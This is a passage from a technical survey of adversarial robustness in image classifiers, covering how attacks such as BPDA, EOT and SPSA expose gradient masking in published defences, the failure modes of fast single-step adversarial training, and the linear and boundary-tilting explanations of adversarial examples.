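Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels of 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4, so the true derivative is zero. BPDA uses the classifier's gradient at 0.4 instead. If that gradient is positive, meaning a brighter pixel raises the loss, the attack raises the pixel until it passes 0.45, where the rounded value jumps to 0.5. With a budget of 0.02, the pixel can't get that far, so the attack's failure would reflect real robustness.

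Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. Because ordinary gradient descent can't handle such inputs, they designed their own attack and trained networks against it. On CIFAR-10 they reported 50% accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added.

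One of their own results pointed to masking. Perturbations transferred from another adversarially trained model lowered the accuracy to 67%, although an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. For the k-th of l levels, Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in

τ̂_k(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

Rounding τ̂_k up to a whole number gives the real encoding. (The paper's formula rounds down, which would always give zero.) The derivative is 1 for each level below the pixel's value and 0 for the rest, so the attack adds up the gradients of the levels that are switched on. This is crude because it ignores the next level that a brighter pixel would switch on. The attack still cut the accuracy of a model defended by the encoding alone to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

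The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below the roughly 50% of an adversarially trained network without the encoding. The defence made the network less robust because training against a weak attack didn't protect it from a strong one.

A BPDA step takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient step, but the attack often needs more steps because each direction is slightly wrong. The attack fails if the stand-in behaves too differently from the real function. The stand-in also has to be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack had no effect against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

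The local intrinsic dimensionality detector flags adversarial images by their distances to their nearest neighbours. The attack avoided the detector's gradient because it is computed for the current neighbours, which change as the image moves. Instead, it used perturbations that fooled the classifier with high confidence, without trying to fool the detector. The detector passed 97% of the perturbed images as harmless, compared with 98% of clean images.

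### The average gradient of a random defence

Some defences transform each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice t may not apply to the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) therefore attacks the average loss, using

∇ E_t[L(t(x))] = E_t[∇L(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ_j ∇L(t_j(x)),

with k fresh random choices at every step. The attacker knows how the defence makes its choices but not which one it will make.

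The random resizing defence enlarges a 299 × 299 image to between 299 and 330 pixels a side and places it at random in a 331 × 331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its inventors tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of these combinations, and the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. They called an attack using many more combinations "computationally impossible".

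EOT doesn't need to cover every combination. Fresh samples make the perturbation work in general, rather than only on a fixed set of combinations. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0.0% and got every image classified as a randomly chosen target class, counting an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

An EOT step that averages k samples requires k forward and backward passes, and the random error shrinks only with the square root of k. If a gradient entry averages 0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1, a single sample has the right sign 54% of the time, ten samples 62% and a hundred samples 84%. Ten samples were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off units inside the network. The attack also had to avoid divisions by numbers close to zero, because these made the gradients explode. The defense's original evaluation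 used only one gradient step.

### Two kinds of averaging

An attacker can also average gradients when the model itself is not random, by adding noise ξ to copies of the input:

(1/k) Σ_j ∇L(x + ξ_j).

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, E[L(x + ξ)], which the model never computes. The attacker uses this loss because it is easier to climb, and must then check that the perturbation fools the original model. The formula resembles EOT, but EOT estimates the gradient of the defended model's average loss in actual use. The two gradients are the same only if the defence itself adds the same noise.

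Smoothing helps when small ripples hide the overall slope. The loss L(x) = x + 0.1·sin(100x) rises by about 1 for each unit of x, but its slope at a given point can be anything from −9 to 11. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 cancels the ripples and gives almost exactly 1, but it takes about 200 samples to bring the random error down to 0.5. Balda and colleagues use a single random shift (k = 1), which is enough to escape a point of zero gradient but not to average out ripples.

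Neither kind of averaging works on a step function. In the rounding example, every noisy copy has a gradient of zero, so their average is also zero, even though the smoothed loss has a nonzero gradient. Image quilting, one of the input transformations in the audit, rebuilds pictures from patches of clean images. It is both random and non-differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues had to combine EOT with BPDA to break it.

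### When the average loss is the wrong target

Even an exact EOT gradient can mislead an attacker. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) studied defences that pick one of several networks at random for each image. The attacker can compute the average over these networks exactly, so there is no sampling error.

In one example, two equally likely linear models have margins 1 − η₁ and 1 − η₂, and the perturbation η has an ℓ2 budget of 1.2. The perturbation (1.2, 0) fools the first model, so it succeeds half the time. Following the averaged gradient instead leads to (0.85, 0.85), where both margins are still 0.15. This fools neither model, even though the average cross-entropy loss is higher there, at 0.62 instead of 0.56.

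Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that PGD on the average loss can miss an existing perturbation in this way even when every network is linear. Their attack, ARC, takes a step against each network in turn and keeps the step unless it raises the ensemble's average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, choosing randomly between two networks had appeared to add about 15 points of robust accuracy to ordinary adversarial training, but under ARC the pair did worse than a single adversarially trained network.

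A mismatch between the loss and the attacker's aim can also make sound gradients look masked. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which send all-or-nothing pulses. Ten PGD steps lowered its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, but a stronger attack with 100 steps left it slightly higher, at 0.056. Both attacks minimised the detector's total confidence, not its accuracy, and the stronger one was far better at that, removing 89% of the detections instead of 29%. This supports their view that the gradients were informative.

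### Estimates from function values

Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, doesn't use backpropagation at all. The version in Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, draws m random lists Δ of +1s and −1s and computes

ĝ = (1/m) Σ_j [ L(x + αΔ_j) − L(x − αΔ_j) ] / (2α) · Δ_j.

Each term measures how much the loss changes along one random direction. For a linear loss with gradient g, the term equals (Δᵀg)Δ. Its average over all possible Δ is g, because the contributions from different coordinates cancel.

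The cancellation is slow in high dimensions. If all 784 gradient entries of an MNIST-sized image are equally large, the random error in one term is 28 times the size of each entry. With m = 16, the error is still seven times that size, and the estimate has the right sign for only about 56% of the pixels. Those 16 directions take 32 runs of the network per step. SPSA is therefore normally weaker than PGD, and if it is stronger, something is wrong with the gradient.

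If α is smaller than the distance to the next jump of a staircase function, both function values are equal and the estimate is zero. SPSA would also have to use the margin instead of the cross-entropy against defensive distillation, because at a logit gap of 200 the cross-entropy rounds to zero at both points.

### Long computations and the defenders' replies

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are designed to replace a suspicious image with a similar one that looks like the training data. Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image of a digit. It runs gradient descent from several random starts to find the z whose image G(z) is closest to the input, and classifies that image instead.

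An attack that backpropagates through this whole loop caused misclassification on fewer than 5% of images for the strongest version, even with no limit on the perturbation. Since an unlimited attack should always succeed, Athalye and colleagues suspected that the loop was breaking the gradient. They sidestepped it by searching over z directly:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c·h(G(z)).

The attack needs only one pass through the generator. It found adversarial digits among the generator's own images, with perturbations 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. A defence that always found the closest generated image would leave these digits unchanged, so the classifier would still misclassify them.

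Defense-GAN doesn't always find the closest image its generator can produce, and its inexact search moved the adversarial digits to other images that the classifier got right. A second attack, which used BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time, leaving the 55% accuracy shown in the table. Athalye and colleagues attribute this remaining accuracy to imperfections in the search, not to the principle behind the defence. They did not establish whether a better attack on the imperfect version exists.

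PixelDefend had ruled out an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA avoided the long computation and reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

Other defenders disputed the terms of the test. The inventors of the input transformations considered it crucial that attackers don't know the random choices made at test time. Athalye and colleagues respected that condition, since their attacks used only the distribution of the choices. The inventors also said that quilting might hold up better against an attacker who didn't know the exact process. That may be true, but the defence would then depend on keeping its design secret. The researchers behind local intrinsic dimensionality replied that they had never meant it as a defence, although their paper had presented it as hard to evade.

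Randomness can still provide a sound defence despite the audit's findings. Dbouk and Shanbhag point to randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise. It comes with a proof that no attack within a certain ℓ2 distance of the image can succeed, whatever gradient the attack uses.

### Diffusion purification

The same problems returned with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A purification defence adds noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model, and classifies the result. The process is long and random, so an attacker needs correct gradients through all the steps and enough random samples.

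According to Talluri (2026) in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, earlier evaluations of purification defences relied on flawed gradients and purified each image only once. Kassis and colleagues corrected both faults in 2025, and the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. Talluri adds that a second group confirmed the finding with a separate framework, DiffHammer. These tests covered only images, so they don't show whether purification is robust for sound or text.

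Testing each image only once can make a randomised defence look much stronger than it is against an attacker who can retry. If a perturbed image fools the defence on 20% of random draws, testing once gives 80% accuracy, but an attacker with ten tries has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Which figure is fair depends on whether the attacker can try again. Athalye and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten rule is stricter on the attacker than either measure, which makes their successes more convincing.

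### Kernel machines in 2026

Yadav and colleagues returned to the kernel classifiers on which gradient descent had failed in 2013. They found several kinds more robust than ordinary neural networks, and compared PGD with SPSA to check for masking. They found it in one family, random feature classifiers with a Laplacian kernel. These approximate a kernel machine by combining thousands of waves with random frequencies. The first two result columns give robust accuracy for such a classifier on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The last two are for an exact machine with a Laplacian kernel on the same data:

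| ℓ∞ budget | Random features, PGD | Random features, SPSA | Exact kernel, PGD | Exact kernel, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% | 69.5% | 83.4% |

At 8/255, PGD overstated the random feature classifier's accuracy by more than 54 points. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the frequencies, which for a Laplacian kernel come from a heavy-tailed distribution, so some are extremely large. A wave with a frequency of 1,000 repeats every 0.006, while a budget of 8/255 spans 0.031 in each direction. The wave's slope at one point is steep but doesn't predict its values a little further away. SPSA compares values a fixed distance apart, which limits how much such a wave can contribute. For a Gaussian kernel, where very large frequencies are rarer, PGD remained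 the stronger attack.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that the other models are free of masking because SPSA did less damage to them than PGD. The test can't establish this, because SPSA with 16 or 32 random directions per step is a weak attack that exposes only severe masking. It also measures the loss at most 0.001 per pixel from the current point, so it would stall along with PGD in a flat region like those of 2013. Han and Rubinstein had broken their ten-class RBF models by changing the objective, but the white-box attacks in the 2026 study all used the cross-entropy loss. The study may therefore overestimate the advantage of kernel machines over neural networks.

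## 2017 onward: training on single-step perturbations and how it fails

PGD training is slow because every attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. With seven attack steps and one weight update, each batch of images needs eight of these passes, while FGSM training needs two. But a network trained on FGSM can resist FGSM almost perfectly and still fail against an attack that takes several steps.

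### Two ways to resist a single step

FGSM training computes the loss at only one perturbed point per image. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out that a flexible network can lower this loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget does much harm, or its loss can curve so sharply near the images that the gradient no longer points toward the harmful perturbations. Both give a low training loss, so minimizing it can produce either one.

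An example with one input shows the second kind. Suppose the budget is 1 and the loss at the clean input is 0.5. For perturbations between −0.1 and 0.1, the loss has a slope of −1. The slope is 3 to the right of this region and 0.5 to the left. FGSM follows the gradient at the clean input and moves to −1, where the loss is only 0.15. The harmful perturbation is +1, where the loss is 3.1. Because the loss at the FGSM point is already low, training on that point changes little and the model remains vulnerable at +1.

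Kurakin and colleagues had reported a related problem in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. After FGSM training, their ImageNet networks could classify perturbed images more accurately than clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM computes its step from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. In logistic regression, for example, the FGSM step is −εy·sign(w), a fixed pattern whose sign reveals y. They recommended steps that don't use the correct label, such as a step towards the least likely class.

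Tramèr and colleagues found that this precaution wasn't enough. They examined a version of Inception v3, a common ImageNet network, that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on least-likely-class steps with budgets of up to 16/256. The single step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. (They write "within 19%" of the optimum, but treat the fall to 7% as a deterioration, so the figures must be shares of the iterative attack's loss.) The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

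The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not flattened the way it does around a saturated softmax. But the gradient pointed in a less useful direction.

The problem appeared with perturbations transferred from another network. The trained network misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 26.6% of images with single-step perturbations computed on the network itself, and 36.3% of images with single-step perturbations computed on Inception v4, an undefended network. An attacker using this method could therefore do more damage without the trained network's weights than with them.

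The trained network's perturbations were also weaker against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from an ordinary Inception v3. Training had made the attack itself weaker, since label leaking alone doesn't explain the lower error rate on Inception v4, which had never learned to recognise the perturbations.

### A random step before the gradient

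If the loss bends only close to the image, an attacker can leave that region before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM attack does this with a random step of size α, followed by a gradient step of size ε − α:

x′ = x + α·sign(z), where z is Gaussian noise

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇L(x′)).

The two steps together change each input coordinate by at most ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient. With α = ε/2, a coordinate moves by the full ε if the two steps have the same sign and returns to its clean value if they don't, so about half the coordinates end up unchanged.

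In the one-input example, the random step leads to 0.5 or −0.5. The slope is positive at both points, so the gradient step now moves toward the harmful perturbation at +1. From 0.5 it reaches +1, and from −0.5 it returns to the clean input. An attack with two gradient steps of 0.5 always fails here, because the first step goes to −0.5 and the second goes back to 0.

The table gives error rates in per cent on ImageNet at ε = 16/256. All three attacks aim for the least likely class.

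| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random first step worked better than a gradient first step. The random step also helped on ordinary networks, which suggests that their losses are less smooth near the images too. But the random step made the perturbations less likely to transfer.

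Training on the stronger attack, R+FGSM, didn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way reached over 90% accuracy against R+FGSM but only 18% against 20-step PGD.

### Perturbations from other networks

A network's weights can't weaken a perturbation that doesn't depend on them. Ensemble adversarial training therefore takes some of its perturbations from other networks, whose weights stay fixed. Half the images in each batch carry a perturbation, and its source alternates at random between the network in training and the fixed ones. These are the error rates for Inception v3, in per cent:

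| Source of perturbations in training | Clean images | White-box single step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| The network itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Itself and two others | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Itself and three others | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

The method made the gradients more informative. A single-step attack reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss with two outside networks and 18% with three, close to the 19% for an ordinary network. But the networks still failed against white-box attacks. R+FGSM and iterative attacks did about as much damage as after ordinary single-step training.

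The method did well in a 2017 competition in which attackers had to submit perturbations without querying the defences. An Inception ResNet v2 trained this way came first among 70 entries in the first round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, and most of the final entries built on it. The runner-up in the final added random resizing and padding, a defence that Athalye and colleagues later broke on a network without adversarial training. The winner of the final, a denoising method, averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from a team that randomly perturbed images before passing them to the published network.

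### Random starts and sudden collapse

Ensemble training left white-box robustness unsolved. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to perturbations from the network in training and changed the random start. They drew it uniformly from the whole budget, took a gradient step of 1.25ε and clipped the result. They also borrowed two general methods for faster training, a learning rate that rises and then falls and 16-bit arithmetic for much of the computation. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

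| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| 7-step PGD, same speed-ups | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues describe the random-start method as equal to PGD training. This is true when compared with Mądry and colleagues' published figure of 45.8%, but PGD training with the same speed-ups was over four points better. The speed-ups account for most of the time saved. Mądry and colleagues' training took 83 hours on Wong and colleagues' hardware. With the speed-ups, reaching 45% robust accuracy took 17 minutes with PGD and 6 minutes with FGSM.

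On ImageNet, the method reached 43% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 in 12 hours. "Free" adversarial training took 52 hours to reach the same level. Free training repeats each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

The two zeros in the table come from what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Training first produces a fairly robust network. Then, within an epoch or two (one or two passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD drops to zero while the network remains robust to FGSM. Running a five-step PGD attack on a single batch after each epoch is enough to detect the collapse. For FGSM training that starts from the clean image, stopping at that point preserved 38.86% robust accuracy, although clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

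Wong and colleagues suspected that single-step training fails because its perturbations lack variety. If pixel limits are ignored, plain FGSM changes each input coordinate by −ε, 0 or ε, so a network could learn to resist only those changes. A random start adds values in between. But with a step of 2ε, clipping sets the change to −ε or ε wherever the gradient is nonzero, and training collapses again.

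### Variety or a shorter step?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, offer a different explanation. A random start followed by clipping makes the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. For a step of size α between 0 and 2ε, the mean squared length is

d(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)),

where d is the number of inputs. At α = 1.25ε, this corresponds to a typical change of 0.89ε per input, or about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. At α = 2ε it is the full ε, so this explanation also predicts the collapse in Wong and colleagues' table.

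Two experiments help distinguish between the explanations. In the first, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on PGD perturbations after setting the change in each input coordinate to −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety in the perturbations was not necessary when the attack took several steps.

In the second, they used FGSM from the clean image and shortened the step to 7/255. With early stopping, this gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. The full step of 8/255 gave 36.4%.

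A random start lets single-step training work at larger perturbation budgets, but training still fails beyond a certain size. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse with gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. In one CIFAR-10 run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

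The collapse doesn't require a deep network. It also occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where one filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. Removing that filter raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find such culprits in deep networks, so they added a general penalty to the loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x+η))), with η drawn uniformly from the budget.

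This penalty, GradAlign, depends on the directions of the gradients but not on their lengths. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts on CIFAR-10, without early stopping:

| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| 2-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| 10-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

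GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower, because each weight update has to differentiate through an input gradient. At 8/255, two-step PGD gives slightly better accuracy than GradAlign and needs three passes per update, compared with two for plain FGSM. GradAlign is worth the extra computation at larger perturbation budgets, where two-step PGD can also suffer catastrophic overfitting.

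The ImageNet results fit this pattern less well. At a budget of 6/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM training reached 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat these compute-intensive runs, so the reversal could be chance.

### Penalties on curvature and nonlinearity

Other penalties aim to make the loss linear or flat without relying on a single-step attack. CURE, a curvature penalty that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed, takes a short step of length h from the clean image along the gradient's signs and penalises

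‖∇L(x+hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²,

where z is the direction of the step. If H is the matrix of second derivatives, this is approximately h²‖Hz‖₂², so it measures curvature in the direction that FGSM follows. GradAlign also compares two gradients, but at a random point and without regard to their lengths.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search for the point where the linear approximation is worst:

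γ = max_{‖η‖_∞ ≤ ε} |L(x+η) − L(x) − ηᵀ∇L(x)|.

For every perturbation within the budget, the triangle inequality gives

|L(x+η) − L(x)| ≤ |ηᵀ∇L(x)| + γ.

A small γ alone doesn't make a network robust, since a loss can be perfectly linear and still steep. Qin and colleagues therefore penalise both terms on the right-hand side. They based their case for linearity on measurements of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, in which training with one or two PGD steps gave γ values of around 10 and training with four or more gave around 0.1.

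Finding the worst point takes several gradient steps, but fewer than PGD training needs. On ImageNet, the method trained five times faster than PGD training and reached 47% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Qin and colleagues compared networks of the same design under a weak and a very strong attack:

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
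| PGD | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| Qin and colleagues' penalty | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

The PGD-trained network scored highest under the weak attack but lost eight points under the strong one, while the network with the linearity penalty lost only three. All four networks use a smooth version of ReLU because the penalty requires a smooth loss.

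### More noise, without clipping

In 2022, *Make Some Noise*, by de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, presented a remedy that takes little computation and is hard to reconcile with the shorter-step explanation. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each input, takes a full step of ε from the noisy image, as long as the step in plain FGSM, and doesn't clip the result to the budget. If the noise and the gradient's signs are unrelated, the typical change per input is 1.53ε, compared with 0.89ε for Wong and colleagues' method.

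N-FGSM nevertheless avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. It matched or beat GradAlign's robust accuracy and trained three times faster. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as a way to vary the training images, not as part of the attack. They found that clipping cancels part of the gradient step, so the perturbation looks more like plain noise. Their networks' loss surfaces were as smooth as those of networks trained with GradAlign, so strong noise may have a similar effect to GradAlign's explicit penalty.

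Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached almost the same method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the network's scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then found they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (2022) also links noise to smoothness, by interpreting the random start as smoothing the loss that the attack is meant to maximise.

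These findings are consistent with each other if the collapse depends on how sharply the loss curves. A shorter step is less affected by the curvature, and strong noise or a penalty reduces the curvature itself. Step length would then be one of several factors in the collapse.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers disagree about what starts the bending. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points to "abnormal" adversarial examples, training images whose loss falls under an attack meant to raise it. The one-input example is one, since FGSM lowers its loss from 0.5 to 0.15. A few appear before the collapse. A penalty on them, called AAER, is meant to stop the distortion from growing.

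Teymourian and colleagues blame training with perturbations of a fixed size and direction. Their collapsed network resisted FGSM steps of 6/255 but often failed at 2/255, which supports Wong and colleagues' suspicion that a network can adapt to particular perturbation sizes. Their method, SORA, compares the gradients before and after the attack step and sets the next maximum step size to

α* = α₀ / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁).

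Here g is the gradient before the step, p contains the signs of g's entries, and g′ is the gradient after the step. With α₀ = 0.02, the maximum step size is about 5/255 if the ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ is zero and about 10/255 if it is 0.5. The maximum is capped when the ratio approaches 1. Training already computes both gradients, so the adjustment adds almost no computation. SORA then draws a random step size below the maximum for each input.

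On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM and AAER each reached only 1.9%. Remedies that work on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on other datasets. SORA seems to benefit more from adapting the maximum step size than from randomising the step. Removing the random step sizes barely changed its accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST, from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive maximum reduced it to 17.2%.

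*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond to a particular trigger in the input. In this account, the perturbation is the trigger, and the network overfits to it. This resembles label leaking and would explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy.

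*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the weights instead of the perturbations. Pan saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Under three-step PGD, which was too weak to reveal the collapse, measured robust accuracy rose to 86%.

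A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout this period. Pan interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift. This is compatible with a bent loss surface and explains why a network doesn't recover, but it doesn't explain what bends the surface.

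Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. The resets don't work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, so Pan combines them with penalties on the difference between the scores for clean and perturbed inputs.

### Accuracy and cost in 2026

Pan compared this method with published results from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which tests fast training methods under one protocol. Every network was tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

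| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

NuAT penalises differences between the clean and perturbed scores across a whole batch, and LIET removes label information during training. Plain FGSM scores above zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on validation images.

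Single-step training can now match this form of PGD training, but it saves less time than it used to. Pan's method took 1.05 hours, the strongest two-pass methods took 0.7 to 0.8 hours, and PGD took about two hours. Weight averaging also makes a large difference. PGD without it reached only 44.3% on CIFAR-10, so beating plain PGD with a single-step method doesn't show that one step is as good as many.

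The resets contributed less than Pan's explanation might suggest. No resets occurred on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the results there come from the penalties alone. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, but four runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate with resets. One collapsed run kept a high validation accuracy under PGD while losing its robustness on test images, and Pan knows of no validation check that would have caught the collapse.

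## How far the linear explanation holds: measurements and proofs since 2016

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation combines two claims. The first is that, near an input, a network is close enough to linear that attackers can use its gradient to find adversarial perturbations. The second is that adversarial perturbations exist because networks are nearly linear. The success of gradient attacks supports the first claim but is weak evidence for the second, since gradients can also help find perturbations that exist for some other reason.

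### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) give a counterexample to the claim that linearity and high dimension together are enough to produce adversarial examples. They generated images of 100 × 100 pixels (10,000 inputs) whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and weighted the right-half pixels about equally. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

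Tanay and Griffin also dispute the argument that many tiny changes add up. The change in a linear score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but so does the score itself if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio of the two stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave about fifty times as many inputs, and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%, and the one with more inputs was no easier to fool. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations with Euclidean lengths of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

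### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to boundaries that separate the classes well but pass very close to the data. Suppose one class lies around (−1, 0) and the other around (1, 0), and the second input hardly varies. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ has its boundary at distance 1 from the class centres. One that uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ makes the same predictions on this data, but its boundary is about 0.1 from the centres. The perturbation (−0.01, −0.1) moves (1, 0) across that boundary, mostly by changing the second input, which doesn't help distinguish the classes. Both classifiers are linear, so linearity can't explain why a perturbation about a tenth the size is enough to fool the second.

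The tilt is the angle between a classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. In the example, the angles are 0° and 84°. Tilting has little effect on accuracy if the data barely vary in the direction of the tilt. For normally distributed data whose variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the predictions.

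On MNIST, the tilt ranged from about 4° when the SVM penalised large weights most strongly to 83° when it penalised them least. With a strong penalty, the perturbations were visible and resembled the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. With a weak penalty, the SVM overfitted its training images, and the perturbations became smaller and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks.

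A classifier can be accurate on clean images and still be fooled by tiny perturbations. Tanay and Griffin rescaled their data so that every direction had the same variance, then trained an SVM on it. The SVM had a test error of only 1.5%, but its tilt was almost exactly 90° and perturbations with a length of around 10⁻¹⁸ fooled it. That length is partly an artefact, because the rescaling magnified rounding errors in directions with no real variation.

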